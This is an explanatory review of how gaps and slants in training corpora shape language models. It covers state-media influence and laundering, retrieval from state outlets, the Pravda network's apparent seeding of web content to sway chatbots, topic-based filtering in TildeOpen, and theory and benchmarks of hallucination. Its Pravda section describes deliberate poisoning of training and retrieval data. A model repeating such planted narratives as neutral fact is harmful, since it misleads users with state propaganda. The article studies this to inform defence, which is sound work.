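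|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Kazakh | 5.3% | 68.0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

In English the share is far smaller, between 0.2% and 0.6% of pages in each crawl.

The *Nature* paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it appeared, companies had retired most of the models it covered. The researchers repeated the main tests on models current in spring 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across 38 countries, the original 37 plus China, the correlation between press freedom and the favorability of answers in the national language was −0.89. According to *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, all nine models in the rerun still gave more favorable answers about China in Chinese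 than in English.

The old and new figures are not strictly comparable because the two studies treated refusals differently. In the original study, refusals went to the judge and usually lost the comparison. For the rerun, the researchers dropped every question that a model refused to answer in either language. *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the site, reports a refusal rate of 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.

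The newer models also completed far more of the official phrases, but changes in the test may account for some of that rise. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the researchers now accept a matching passage anywhere in a model's output. They applied this rule to all the models, but the new ones had more chances to match because they could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the old ones. The new models were also told to continue the text without comment.

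Comparing a model's Chinese and English answers can miss a bias that appears in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers were more favorable to China than its English ones only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favorable. *Cross-Model Audit*, which also compares models within each language, ranks it the most favorable to China in both. A company could also close the gap between languages by translating every question into English before the model reads it. State media would still influence the model, but comparing languages would no longer detect it.

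### How well the inference holds

If English-language writing about authoritarian governments is unusually hostile, answers in any other language will look favorable by comparison. To check for this, Waight and colleagues repeated the 37-country comparison with Spanish and then Chinese as the baseline instead of English. They found the same pattern, except for Claude 3 Sonnet when Chinese was the baseline.

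Comparisons with free countries make two explanations other than state control of the media less likely, but do not exclude them, since countries with controlled media differ from free ones in many other ways. The first is that people may write more warmly about their own country in their own language without any pressure from the state. That should raise favorability in free countries too, and it did not. The second is that models may fall back on bland, official-sounding answers in languages they know poorly, such as Turkmen and Tajik. Estonian and Lithuanian are also small languages, but the group they belong to, which has the freest press, showed no such tilt.

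The evidence is weaker where it relies on models as judges. GPT-4o graded the GPT models and Claude 3 Opus graded the Claude models, so a judge sometimes graded its own answers. For the Chinese–English comparison, the researchers had three people label a random sample and used their majority vote to correct the judges' errors, which barely changed the results. In the 37-country study, GPT-4o also translated the questions and answers and chose which political leaders to ask about. The researchers got similar results there with a different judge, but two models can make the same mistakes in Turkmen. For most models in the rerun, they averaged the scores of six judges from five developers, which reduces the risk of one judge's bias.

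In the pretraining experiment, ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favorable to China. The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is therefore that part of the gap in commercial models comes from everyday Chinese text. The state influences that text too, because censors remove criticism from it, but censorship works differently from scripted news. The six studies do not separate the effects of censorship from those of scripted news.

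Waight and colleagues concede that "no single study is bullet-proof" and base their case on the six studies together. This is reasonable because the studies have different weaknesses. GPT-4o's different answers in Chinese can't be due to the order in which Llama 2 was trained on its articles, and national pride doesn't explain why scripted articles shifted Llama 2's answers more than unscripted ones on the same topics. State control of the media is the simplest explanation that covers all six results. There is strong evidence that it influences commercial models, but much weaker evidence of how much.

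The researchers call this effect laundering, in which a model turns a government's message into text that looks objective and has no visible author. Unlike a reader of *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, someone who reads the same claim in a chatbot's answer cannot see who published it. Much of this happens before training, since a copy on a machine manufacturer's website already lacks the state's name. It can also happen without governments intending it. In an article for Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026), the researchers write that they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past, though they expect attempts in future.

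### State media as a retrieved source

State media can also affect an answer when a system looks up documents. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, in which a model had to choose which country a territory belongs to. They let four models retrieve articles from state media and measured how often the English answers agreed with Wikipedia. Agreement fell in 8 of 16 combinations of model and source, and rose in 2. When the models retrieved from Wikipedia instead, agreement rose in 7 of 8. Agreement with Wikipedia is a rough measure of accuracy for territorial disputes, and it favors Wikipedia as a source.

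The choice of outlets greatly affected the answers. Answers diverged most between languages when a question in Russian retrieved only Russian outlets, a question in Ukrainian only Ukrainian ones, and so on. In that setup, they diverged more when the articles were in English, which governments use to address foreigners, than in the national language. When the system drew on outlets from all the claimants, its answers were more consistent across languages but agreed least with Wikipedia. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Li and colleagues leave testing newer ones to later work.

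An open pool of articles is unlikely to be balanced. Researchers comparing Russian and Ukrainian coverage collected 215,984 English articles from Russian state-controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. The Russian outlets typically describe Crimea as "rejoining" Russia, while the Ukrainian outlets describe Russia as annexing it. A system that searches in English will therefore find many more articles with the Russian wording.

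### Seeding the web on purpose

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that appear to be written for machines. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab judges in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain language models. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network had about 150 sites, which republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produce no original content. Pulse-Z, a European news site, cites the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that counted about 6,000 articles a day in 2024 and up to 23,000 a day at a later peak.

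The evidence that this works is weaker than the evidence on China. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers and debunked them in 48%. NewsGuard had asked about claims it already knew the network was spreading, so these figures do not describe ordinary use. They also do not separate claims learned in training from claims a chatbot found by searching the web while answering. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributes the problem to training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard statement it quotes refers to "the retrieved data" of chatbots. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an article on whether Russia is succeeding or the alarm is a moral panic.

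DFRLab's audit, published in April 2026, found the Pravda network's pages in Common Crawl and reports further signs that models have absorbed them. Pages in a crawl must still pass a developer's filters before a model is trained on them. Removing duplicates should exclude an especially large share of a network of copied articles, although translations and rewritten versions may survive. Nobody has yet run the equivalent of the Llama 2 experiment on Pravda articles, or traced a chatbot's answer from memory back to one of them.

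### What a filter removes

Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* relays NewsGuard's argument that leaving such sites out would fail, because the network keeps adding new domains and the same claims appear on the sites it copies from. Only a small share of the Chinese matches were on known official sites, which points to the same problem.

Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, went further for its open model TildeOpen, which covers 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report in *TildeOpen LLM* that they first blocked web domains linked to propaganda and disinformation, but still found anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text. They then used an algorithm to group the Russian documents into 200 clusters by the words they shared, and deleted the clusters whose keywords related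 to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

The method filters documents by subject, and a cluster's keywords do not show which side a document takes. A Kremlin article about the war in Ukraine and a report on it by an exiled Russian newspaper share much of their vocabulary, so the filter would probably remove both. It might also remove a Russian support page for gay teenagers. The model then has to learn about these subjects mostly from text in its other languages, whose press has its own slants, and from whatever Russian text the filter missed. Bergmanis and colleagues tested the base model on grammar, reading comprehension and exam questions, none of which would show whether its political answers had changed.

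Keeping the propaganda would also have been an editorial decision, and a Latvian company has good reason to exclude it. But someone who asks TildeOpen in Russian about the war cannot tell from the answer that the developers deleted most of what they identified as Russian writing on the subject. Tilde published its method, but a company with a secret corpus can delete similar material without telling anyone. Outsiders would have to guess from the model's answers whether a gap came from a censor, a crawler or the company's own filter.

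## Why facts seen once lead to confident errors

Some gaps in a corpus exist because people record most facts about their lives once, if at all, rather than because of censorship, crawling or filtering. A model can still produce a sentence that seems to state a fact missing from its training data. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

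### Arbitrary and systematic facts

A birthday is an arbitrary fact. Knowing a million people's birthdays does not help predict the next person's, so a model can only guess a date that was not in its training data. Other facts are systematic. A model that has learned how numbers work can get it right that 17 is less than 124,398, even if that comparison never appeared in its training data.

The distinction comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), whose theory covers only arbitrary facts. Errors on systematic facts have other causes, and better models can remove them. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that reasons step by step, spelled out the word and counted one, but reasoning can't produce an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's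 birthday.

Many facts partly follow a pattern. What a person ate for lunch last Tuesday is usually arbitrary, but if she eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and correctly predict Tuesday's lunch even if that meal isn't in its training data.

### Estimating what a corpus has missed

In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a way to estimate from a corpus alone how much it leaves out. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of facts seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. It estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next observation will be something new.

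Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 mentions of people's birthdays at random, and 200 of them concern someone who appears only once. The chance that the next mention will concern someone new is then about 200/1,000, or 20%. To see why, imagine 1,001 mentions in random order. The last one is new if its subject appears nowhere among the other 1,000. Each mention is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one is new equals the share of the 1,001 whose subject appears only once. That share is nearly the same among the 1,000 mentions already collected. The typical error of this estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of mentions collected.

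For facts in training data, this share is called the singleton rate, or the monofact rate in some papers. Singletons matter in the theory because their number indicates how many facts the model has never seen. A model doesn't necessarily get the singletons themselves wrong, since one with a perfect memory would get all of them right.

### The Kalai–Vempala bound

Kalai and Vempala consider a model that writes statements without a prompt. They assume that each training document contains at most one fact, and that all of these facts are true. Under some further assumptions, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

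hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

- The hallucination rate is the share of the model's statements that are false.
- Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text it learned from. To calculate it, one groups statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, and compares those probabilities with the group's average frequency in real text. If they agree in every group, miscalibration is zero.
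- The sparsity term, 3e⁻ˢ/δ, depends on how rare true statements are, since e⁻ˢ is the ratio of true statements to false ones.
- The last term allows for error in the Good–Turing estimate, with n the number of training documents.

Suppose the singleton rate is 0.20, there are one million documents, and we want 95% confidence, so δ is 0.05. Then ln(6/0.05) is 4.79. Multiplying this by 6 and dividing by one million gives 0.0000287, whose square root is about 0.005. Subtracting that from 0.20 gives a floor of about 0.195, before subtracting miscalibration and the sparsity term.

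The sparsity term is negligible for lunches because wrong combinations of dish, place and day vastly outnumber right ones. But a birthday without a year has only 364 wrong answers, so the term is 3/(364 × 0.05), or 0.165, and the floor falls to 0.03. More data does not shrink this term, because it does not depend on n. For full dates of birth over a century, with about 36,500 wrong answers, the term is only 0.0016.

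The bound holds because a well-calibrated model gives unseen statements about as much total probability as they have in real text, an amount called the missing mass. Nearly all the unseen statements it could make are false, and nothing in the training data marks the few true ones, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

This holds even though every training document is true. A model could avoid all errors by reciting training documents, but it would predict very poorly, because it would give new sentences a probability of zero and the penalty −log p would be infinite. To predict new text well, it has to give some probability to statements absent from its training documents. Errors in the corpus would add to the model's errors.

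### Why a calibrated model can still be wrong

Kalai and Vempala also describe a model showing that the floor could be raised only slightly. When the singleton rate is 0.20, the model repeats a random fact from its training data 80% of the time and makes up a random unseen statement 20% of the time. It is almost perfectly calibrated, because about 80% of the facts in new text will be ones it has seen and about 20% will be new. But nearly all of its made-up statements are false, so its error rate is about 20%.

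The model's probabilities match how often new facts occur, but they don't show which claims are true. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated in the same way, but those forecasts are little help in choosing a dry day.

If a model has no information about a person's birthday, it should give each date a probability of 1/365. If the system then picks one date at random according to these probabilities, the answer will be wrong 364 times in 365. The user sees only the date, not the probabilities that would show the uncertainty. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates are what we would expect if its probabilities were spread over many days. A system that always picks the most likely date would give the same wrong date every time, so asking again would not reveal the uncertainty.

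### The Is-It-Valid reduction

The 2025 paper, which Vempala also co-wrote, derives these errors from a more general result. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with recognising one. They imagine a test, called Is-It-Valid, in which half the examples are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test. If there are E possible errors, the model counts as labelling a statement valid when it gives the statement a probability above 1/E. If V is the number of valid statements, then

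error rate when writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − calibration gap

The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold and those statements' total share of real text.

The proof relies on the test being half valid statements and half errors. Twice the misclassification rate therefore equals the share of errors that are labelled valid plus the share of valid statements that are labelled invalid.

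Suppose the model labels k of the E errors valid. Each has a probability above 1/E, so the model writes one of them with a probability of at least k/E, which is the share of errors mislabelled. Valid text labelled invalid lies below the threshold. The model writes statements below the threshold at least as often as such text occurs, minus the calibration gap. Valid statements can account for a probability of at most V/E there, because there are V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest must be errors. Adding the error probabilities above and below the threshold gives the result.

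Kalai and colleagues also show why pretraining should make the calibration gap small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling that probability down or up would reduce the training loss. The size of the gap equals the slope of the loss under this scaling, which is zero when the loss is at a minimum.

The reduction also covers errors caused by a poor model. A trigram model, an older type, predicts each word from the two before it. In both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", those two words are "out of", so the model makes the same prediction whether the correct ending is "her mind" or "his mind". Its error rate on this pair is at least one half, no matter how much text it was trained on.

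For arbitrary facts, the reduction again gives a lower bound based on the singleton rate, but this version also accounts for questions and "I don't know" answers. A singleton here is a question answered exactly once in the training data. This version suits birthdays better because it assumes that each person has one correct date, unrelated to anyone else's. The table compares the two lower bounds for birthdays without a year, assuming a singleton rate of 0.20 and perfect calibration.

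| Bound | Confidence | Training examples | Sparsity term | Sampling term | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala | 95% | 1 million | 0.165 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| Kalai and Vempala | 99% | 1 million | 0.824 | 0.006 | none |
| Kalai and colleagues | 99% | 1 million | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| Kalai and colleagues | 99% | 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.189 |

The newer bound needs far more data to be informative, but it then comes close to the rule of thumb that the error rate is at least the singleton rate. This error rate is an average over questions as they occur in the training text, so people will see more errors than average if they mostly ask about village organists and fewer if they mostly ask about Einstein.

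### How abstention escapes the bound

Suppose 20% of the questions that real text answers with a date are about people who don't appear in the model's training data. If the model replies "I don't know" to all of these and answers the rest correctly, its error rate is zero. But real text gives a date for that 20%, so the model's calibration gap is 0.20, and the floor on its error rate falls to zero.

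Pretraining gives a model little reason to admit ignorance. People who start a sentence giving someone's date of birth usually know the date, so few such sentences end with an admission that the writer does not know it. A model that matches the frequencies in text will therefore rarely end one that way.

Despite its title, the 2023 paper does not conclude that hallucination is inevitable. As a counterexample, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also rejects the claim, because "language models can abstain when uncertain".

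Post-training can move a model away from the frequencies in text. In OpenAI's tests, whose results both papers reprint, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This fits the theory, but the tests used multiple-choice questions, so they measured a different kind of calibration. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing that remains to how developers grade models.

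### Assumptions that real text breaks

Real pages contain many facts, and some are clues to others. An obituary may give a woman's age and the day she died but not her date of birth, which narrows her birth year to one or two. Unseen dates are then not equally likely. Kalai and Vempala allow for this with a weaker version of the bound, in which the most likely unseen statement can be up to r times as likely as the average one. This multiplies the sparsity term by r. If clues narrow a century of possible dates to a single year for everyone, r is about 100, and the term rises from 0.0016 to about 0.16. The term is the same for birthdays without a year, because about 365 dates remain in both cases.

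The Good–Turing estimate also assumes the training documents are independent random draws, and developers break this assumption when they remove duplicates. A fact from a widely copied news story can then count as a singleton, so the singleton rate overstates how much the original crawl missed.

Neither paper measures the singleton rate of a real corpus. The 20% for birthdays and Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that half of all posts about lunches might be singletons are both illustrations. The theory is more useful for identifying which kinds of facts are at risk than for predicting how often a particular chatbot will be wrong.

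The bound also doesn't account for invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented court cases, and models often invent scholarly references too. Most published articles appear several times online, in indexes, on CVs and in other articles' reference lists, so few are singletons and the bound gives no reason for a model to invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store so many titles, in which case the facts were in the corpus but training failed to preserve them.

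### Giving up calibration is not enough

If calibrated models hallucinate, one might hope that an uncalibrated model could avoid it and still make new statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that it almost certainly cannot, at least for arbitrary facts. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements outside its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

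hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δU))

where K is the largest possible number of true statements and U is the number of unseen ones. For full dates of birth over a century, K/U is at most about 1/36,500. At 95% confidence, at least 99.9% of the probability that the model gives to new statements therefore falls on false ones.

Das and Srivastava's result does not require calibration or the assumption that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency in text. Without that assumption, Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes useless once the corpus is large enough. Das and Srivastava can also express their result in terms of the missing mass, but that version again includes miscalibration and divides the missing mass by K + 1. With a million true statements, a missing mass of 0.20 would give a floor of at most 0.0000002. Their result therefore mainly identifies the cause, which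 is making new statements with no way of telling which are true.

Their experiment is less convincing than the proof. They used 2,350 customer reviews to train simple models that predict each word from the one to six words before it, then had people and language models judge whether the output could be a review. The share of outputs that failed this test closely followed the share that was new. But text that fails is usually garbled, unlike a hallucination, which is fluent and false.

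### New truths as well as new falsehoods

Das and Srivastava still assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but in science, known materials provide clues about which unknown ones could exist. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) adds a "frontier" of plausible candidates to the theory, each with a probability of being true between α and β. The expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods on the frontier then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). On average, the model makes one discovery for each falsehood if every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, and one for every nine falsehoods if every candidate has a 10% chance.

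A high singleton rate means much remains unseen, so it should raise a model's rate of discoveries as well as its rate of errors. The researchers tested this with two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B. In one task, a model had to propose a material's formula from its chemical elements, desired properties and a partial description of its structure. The researchers used a November 2024 database snapshot for training and tested on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 snapshot. In another task, a model had to find a single edit to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of gene activity.

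The training sets had singleton rates from 0% to 100% but were all the same size. Discoveries rose with the singleton rate in both tasks and both models. To check that variety was not the real cause, a further test used sets of 10,000 examples that all drew on 5,000 combinations of elements, with singleton rates from 0% to 40%. Discoveries still rose with the singleton rate. On materials left out of the 2024 snapshot's training sets, gpt-oss-20b also hallucinated more as the singleton rate went up.

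A singleton in the materials task is a combination of elements that occurs once. Because the same elements can form different compounds, as hydrogen and oxygen form both water and hydrogen peroxide, one example can teach a model something useful about others. With birthdays, by contrast, extra singletons indicate more missing facts but don't improve guesses. The experiment shows that removing rare examples could keep a model from making discoveries in fields with patterns to learn, but it doesn't justify tolerating invented dates.

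### What happens when developers repeat some facts

In the materials task, the benefit disappeared when the researchers trained on the same second-stage data three or five times. Discoveries no longer rose with the singleton rate, and repetition increased calibration error most where that rate was high. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, deliberately repeated training data to test whether miscalibration could reduce hallucination, as the Kalai–Vempala bound allows.

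The first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Such a model can combine true pairs from different records into a film that does not exist. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is half the increase the singleton rate alone would suggest, and it is compatible with the bound only because miscalibration also grew. In some cases, counting about 6% of the training examples one extra time halved hallucination.

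The researchers then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. For T5-small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%, at a singleton rate of about 28%. For two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. The reduction of up to 40% reported in the paper's abstract is therefore weak evidence of what a chatbot developer could expect.

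Even where repetition reduced hallucination, it helped less than it seems to have. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the models wrote freely, and they suggest that repetition works by making a model favor facts it has learned well. A model can then make fewer false statements by writing about easier subjects. When they asked T5-small to fill in a named person's details, its accuracy stayed close to its level before the repetition, while a normally trained model kept improving. When a user asks about an obscure person, the model cannot avoid the error by writing about someone better known.

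## What models do with rare and invented names

The singleton bound gives an average error rate for a whole corpus, so it cannot predict how a model will answer a particular question, such as when a village chapel got its organ. To study individual questions, researchers estimate how much training text supports each answer and compare that with the model's accuracy.

### Accuracy and exposure

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched several open corpora for documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had around ten such documents in its corpus, and more than 55% of those that had 10,000.

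The counts are rough. In a check of 300 questions, only 33% of the sampled documents contained enough information to answer the question, so a count of ten documents may include three or four useful ones.

People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained one model on C4 and another on C4 without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions with few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that relevant documents improve accuracy on well-covered facts, but it provides little evidence of this for rare ones.

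*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, the test on which the largest Olmo 3 model scored 30.9%. PopQA has about 14,000 questions, and the researchers measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. On those 4,000, open models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, so greater size helped mainly with popular subjects. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since a person's name often hints at their nationality.

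Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models that good accuracy on rare facts might take a quadrillion parameters. That estimate assumes developers change only the model's size, but they can also repeat chosen pages in training or let the model retrieve documents. With retrieval, a 2.7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on Mallen and colleagues' 4,000 least popular questions.

Frequency is less useful for predicting whether a particular answer is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the open RedPajama models and counted how often the word sequences in each question and answer appeared there. When they compared a random question the model answered correctly with one it answered wrongly, the correctly answered question had the more frequent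 wording only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probability the model assigned to its own answer predicted errors better. Adding the counts to this probability raised the accuracy of the best error detector from 77.6% to 78.1% on one set of trivia questions and from 64.2% to 73.3% on another, though results on the second set varied widely between runs.

The signal is weak partly because a question about a rare fact can contain common words. A question about the name of Einstein's dentist, for example, includes Einstein's name, which is far more common than the dentist's. Accuracy depends on how often the text links the subject to the answer. Kandpal and colleagues also found that when fewer than five documents mentioned the two together, counting mentions of either one alone no longer predicted accuracy.

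### Concepts that do not exist

These studies scored "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so they don't measure how often a model makes something up. Questions about things that don't exist avoid this problem, because any date or place in the answer must be invented. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains 62,411 nonexistent concepts made by recombining parts of real ones. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and pieces of conference titles became "Methods in Intelligent Human". Jung and Gonen discarded any concept that appeared in a version of Dolma with 3.4 billion documents.

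They tested six open models on the full set and 17 more on parts of it. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether each response declined to answer, and counted those that did not as hallucinations. Across the six models, the hallucination rate was 16.2% for questions about whether a concept exists and 33.4% for questions about what it means. The table gives rates for a subset of about 1,000 invented names of events, works and places.

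| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 48% | 20% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 4% | 58% | 38% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 38% | 26% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9% | 19% | 11% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |

GPT-OSS usually denied that a name existed when asked directly, but when asked for a location, it gave one for the same kind of name 68% of the time. A question such as "Where did it take place?" presupposes that the event happened, and most of the models answered as if it had. For instance, Gemma 3 placed an invented "Delta Air train crash" in North Tarrytown, New York.

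Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on three of the four questions about names and about the same on the other. Llama's 70-billion-parameter version explained invented technical terms 51% of the time, compared with 26% for the 8-billion version. Specialist training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma hallucinated about invented medical terms far less than the general model (47% against 90%), while a legal version of Mistral hallucinated about invented legal terms more than the general model (90% against 64%).

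The rates for "What is it?" probably overstate the problem. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis", which a doctor would probably take to mean a rash caused by the drug levamisole. A model that gives this reading without saying it is a guess counts as hallucinating. Dates and places that a model makes up can't be defended as reasonable readings of the name.

Low rates can also be misleading, because the models that declined most often on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to decline more often on real ones. Jung and Gonen hand-checked 64 responses in which a model declined, and 11 still contained a false or invented claim about something related.

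To find out whether the results apply to real but obscure names, Jung and Gonen compared how often models declined to answer about different kinds of concepts. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate for invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with the rate for real concepts found at most 15 times in Dolma, and at 0.31 with the rate for common concepts. Models therefore respond to rare names much as they do to invented ones, although the comparison doesn't show how many of their answers about rare names are false.

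Searching the web first helps chatbots decline to answer questions about invented names, because the search usually finds nothing. Jung and Gonen caution that a search for a rare real name may return a few pages, and the model can still make up the rest.

### How a frequent neighbour displaces the right answer

A detail that a model invents often belongs to something better known. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence describing an eminent physicist who was not the author of special relativity. A model asked to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein may still pick Einstein. The sentence rules him out but contains the phrase most closely tied to his name.

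Hu and colleagues describe this as a contest between associations, which one can write as odds:

odds of the right answer = (prior odds) × (how strongly the question favors the right answer)

The prior odds reflect how common each association was in training. Suppose they favor Einstein by 50 to 1. A reader who understands the word "not" gives Einstein no chance. If a model treats the sentence as favoring Fermi by 20 to 1, the odds still favor Einstein by 50 to 20. The researchers also prove that the more frequent association wins, but the proof assumes that the question does not change the balance between the two candidates, so the experiments are more informative than the proof.

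Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fit two similar scientists until a final fact ruled one out. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, with web search off, chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases when given only the two names and the description. For many of these errors, the model gave the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately. Models make the same kind of error on everyday questions. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, many recommend walking, presumably because text often links short distances with walking.

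In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, some of the same researchers (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) then looked for the words that led the model to the wrong answer. They used 91 questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered wrongly, each with strong clues for both the right and the wrong scientist. When they asked each question ten more times, the model named the right scientist in 37.9% of attempts. Neutralising the phrase supporting the wrong scientist, by replacing its internal representation with an average one, raised the figure to 52.4%. Neutralising a random phrase of the same length left it at 38.0%, and neutralising the phrase supporting the right scientist cut it to 15.4%.

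This shows that particular phrases make a model more likely to give the wrong name, but not that frequency in training causes the effect. To test whether it does, Tong and colleagues made up 50 pairs of people and controlled the text about them used to train three small models.

- **Training text.** Each of the 100 people appeared in 40 sentences. Each pair had two institutions. Training linked the first institution more often to one person, and the second more often to the other. The weaker link always appeared in 2 sentences, while the stronger one appeared in 2 to 28, depending on the dose. The remaining sentences stated a neutral fact.
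- **Training.** For every dose, the researchers started again from the original model and trained only its last four blocks of layers, going through the 4,000 sentences twice. They ran each dose with three random seeds.
- **Question.** The prompt contained biographies of both people, and both biographies mentioned the same institution, so it gave no reason to prefer either person. Other facts in the prompt settled the answer.
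- **Measure.** The researchers compared the average log-probability per token of the wrong name with that of the right name. They then calculated how much this difference grew when the shared institution was the one that training had tied to the wrong person instead of the right one.

If frequency had no effect, the result would be about zero at every dose. The table gives averages over the three seeds.

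| Sentences with the stronger link (weaker link: 2) | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.055 | 0.013 | 0.059 |
| 15 | 0.131 | 0.014 | 0.095 |
| 21 or 22 | 0.200 | 0.024 | 0.285 |
| 28 | 0.232 | 0.064 | 0.564 |
| Slope from lowest to highest dose | 0.221 | 0.054 | 0.531 |

The slope was positive in all nine runs, although in some the effect fell from one dose to the next. At the highest dose, switching the institution multiplied the per-token odds of the wrong name by about 1.76 in Ministral (e to the power 0.564) and by about 1.07 in Llama. Tong and colleagues do not explain the tenfold difference in slope, so one model's result cannot be used to predict another's.

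Both people in a pair appeared equally often, so the experiment tested the effect of how often text links a name to a clue, not of how famous the person is. It also gave finished models a little extra training and measured a shift in preference, not how many answers changed. Within those limits, it shows that the link learned in training had a causal effect on the choice, even though the prompt gave no reason to connect the institution with one person rather than the other.

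### Features that mark a name as known

A model could avoid many of these errors by declining to answer whenever a name is unfamiliar. Some models contain internal signals that could support this. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such signals in Google's Gemma 2 using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They counted a player, film, city or song as familiar if the model could give at least two correct facts about it, and as unfamiliar if it could give none. Some features were active almost only on familiar names, and others almost only on unfamiliar ones.

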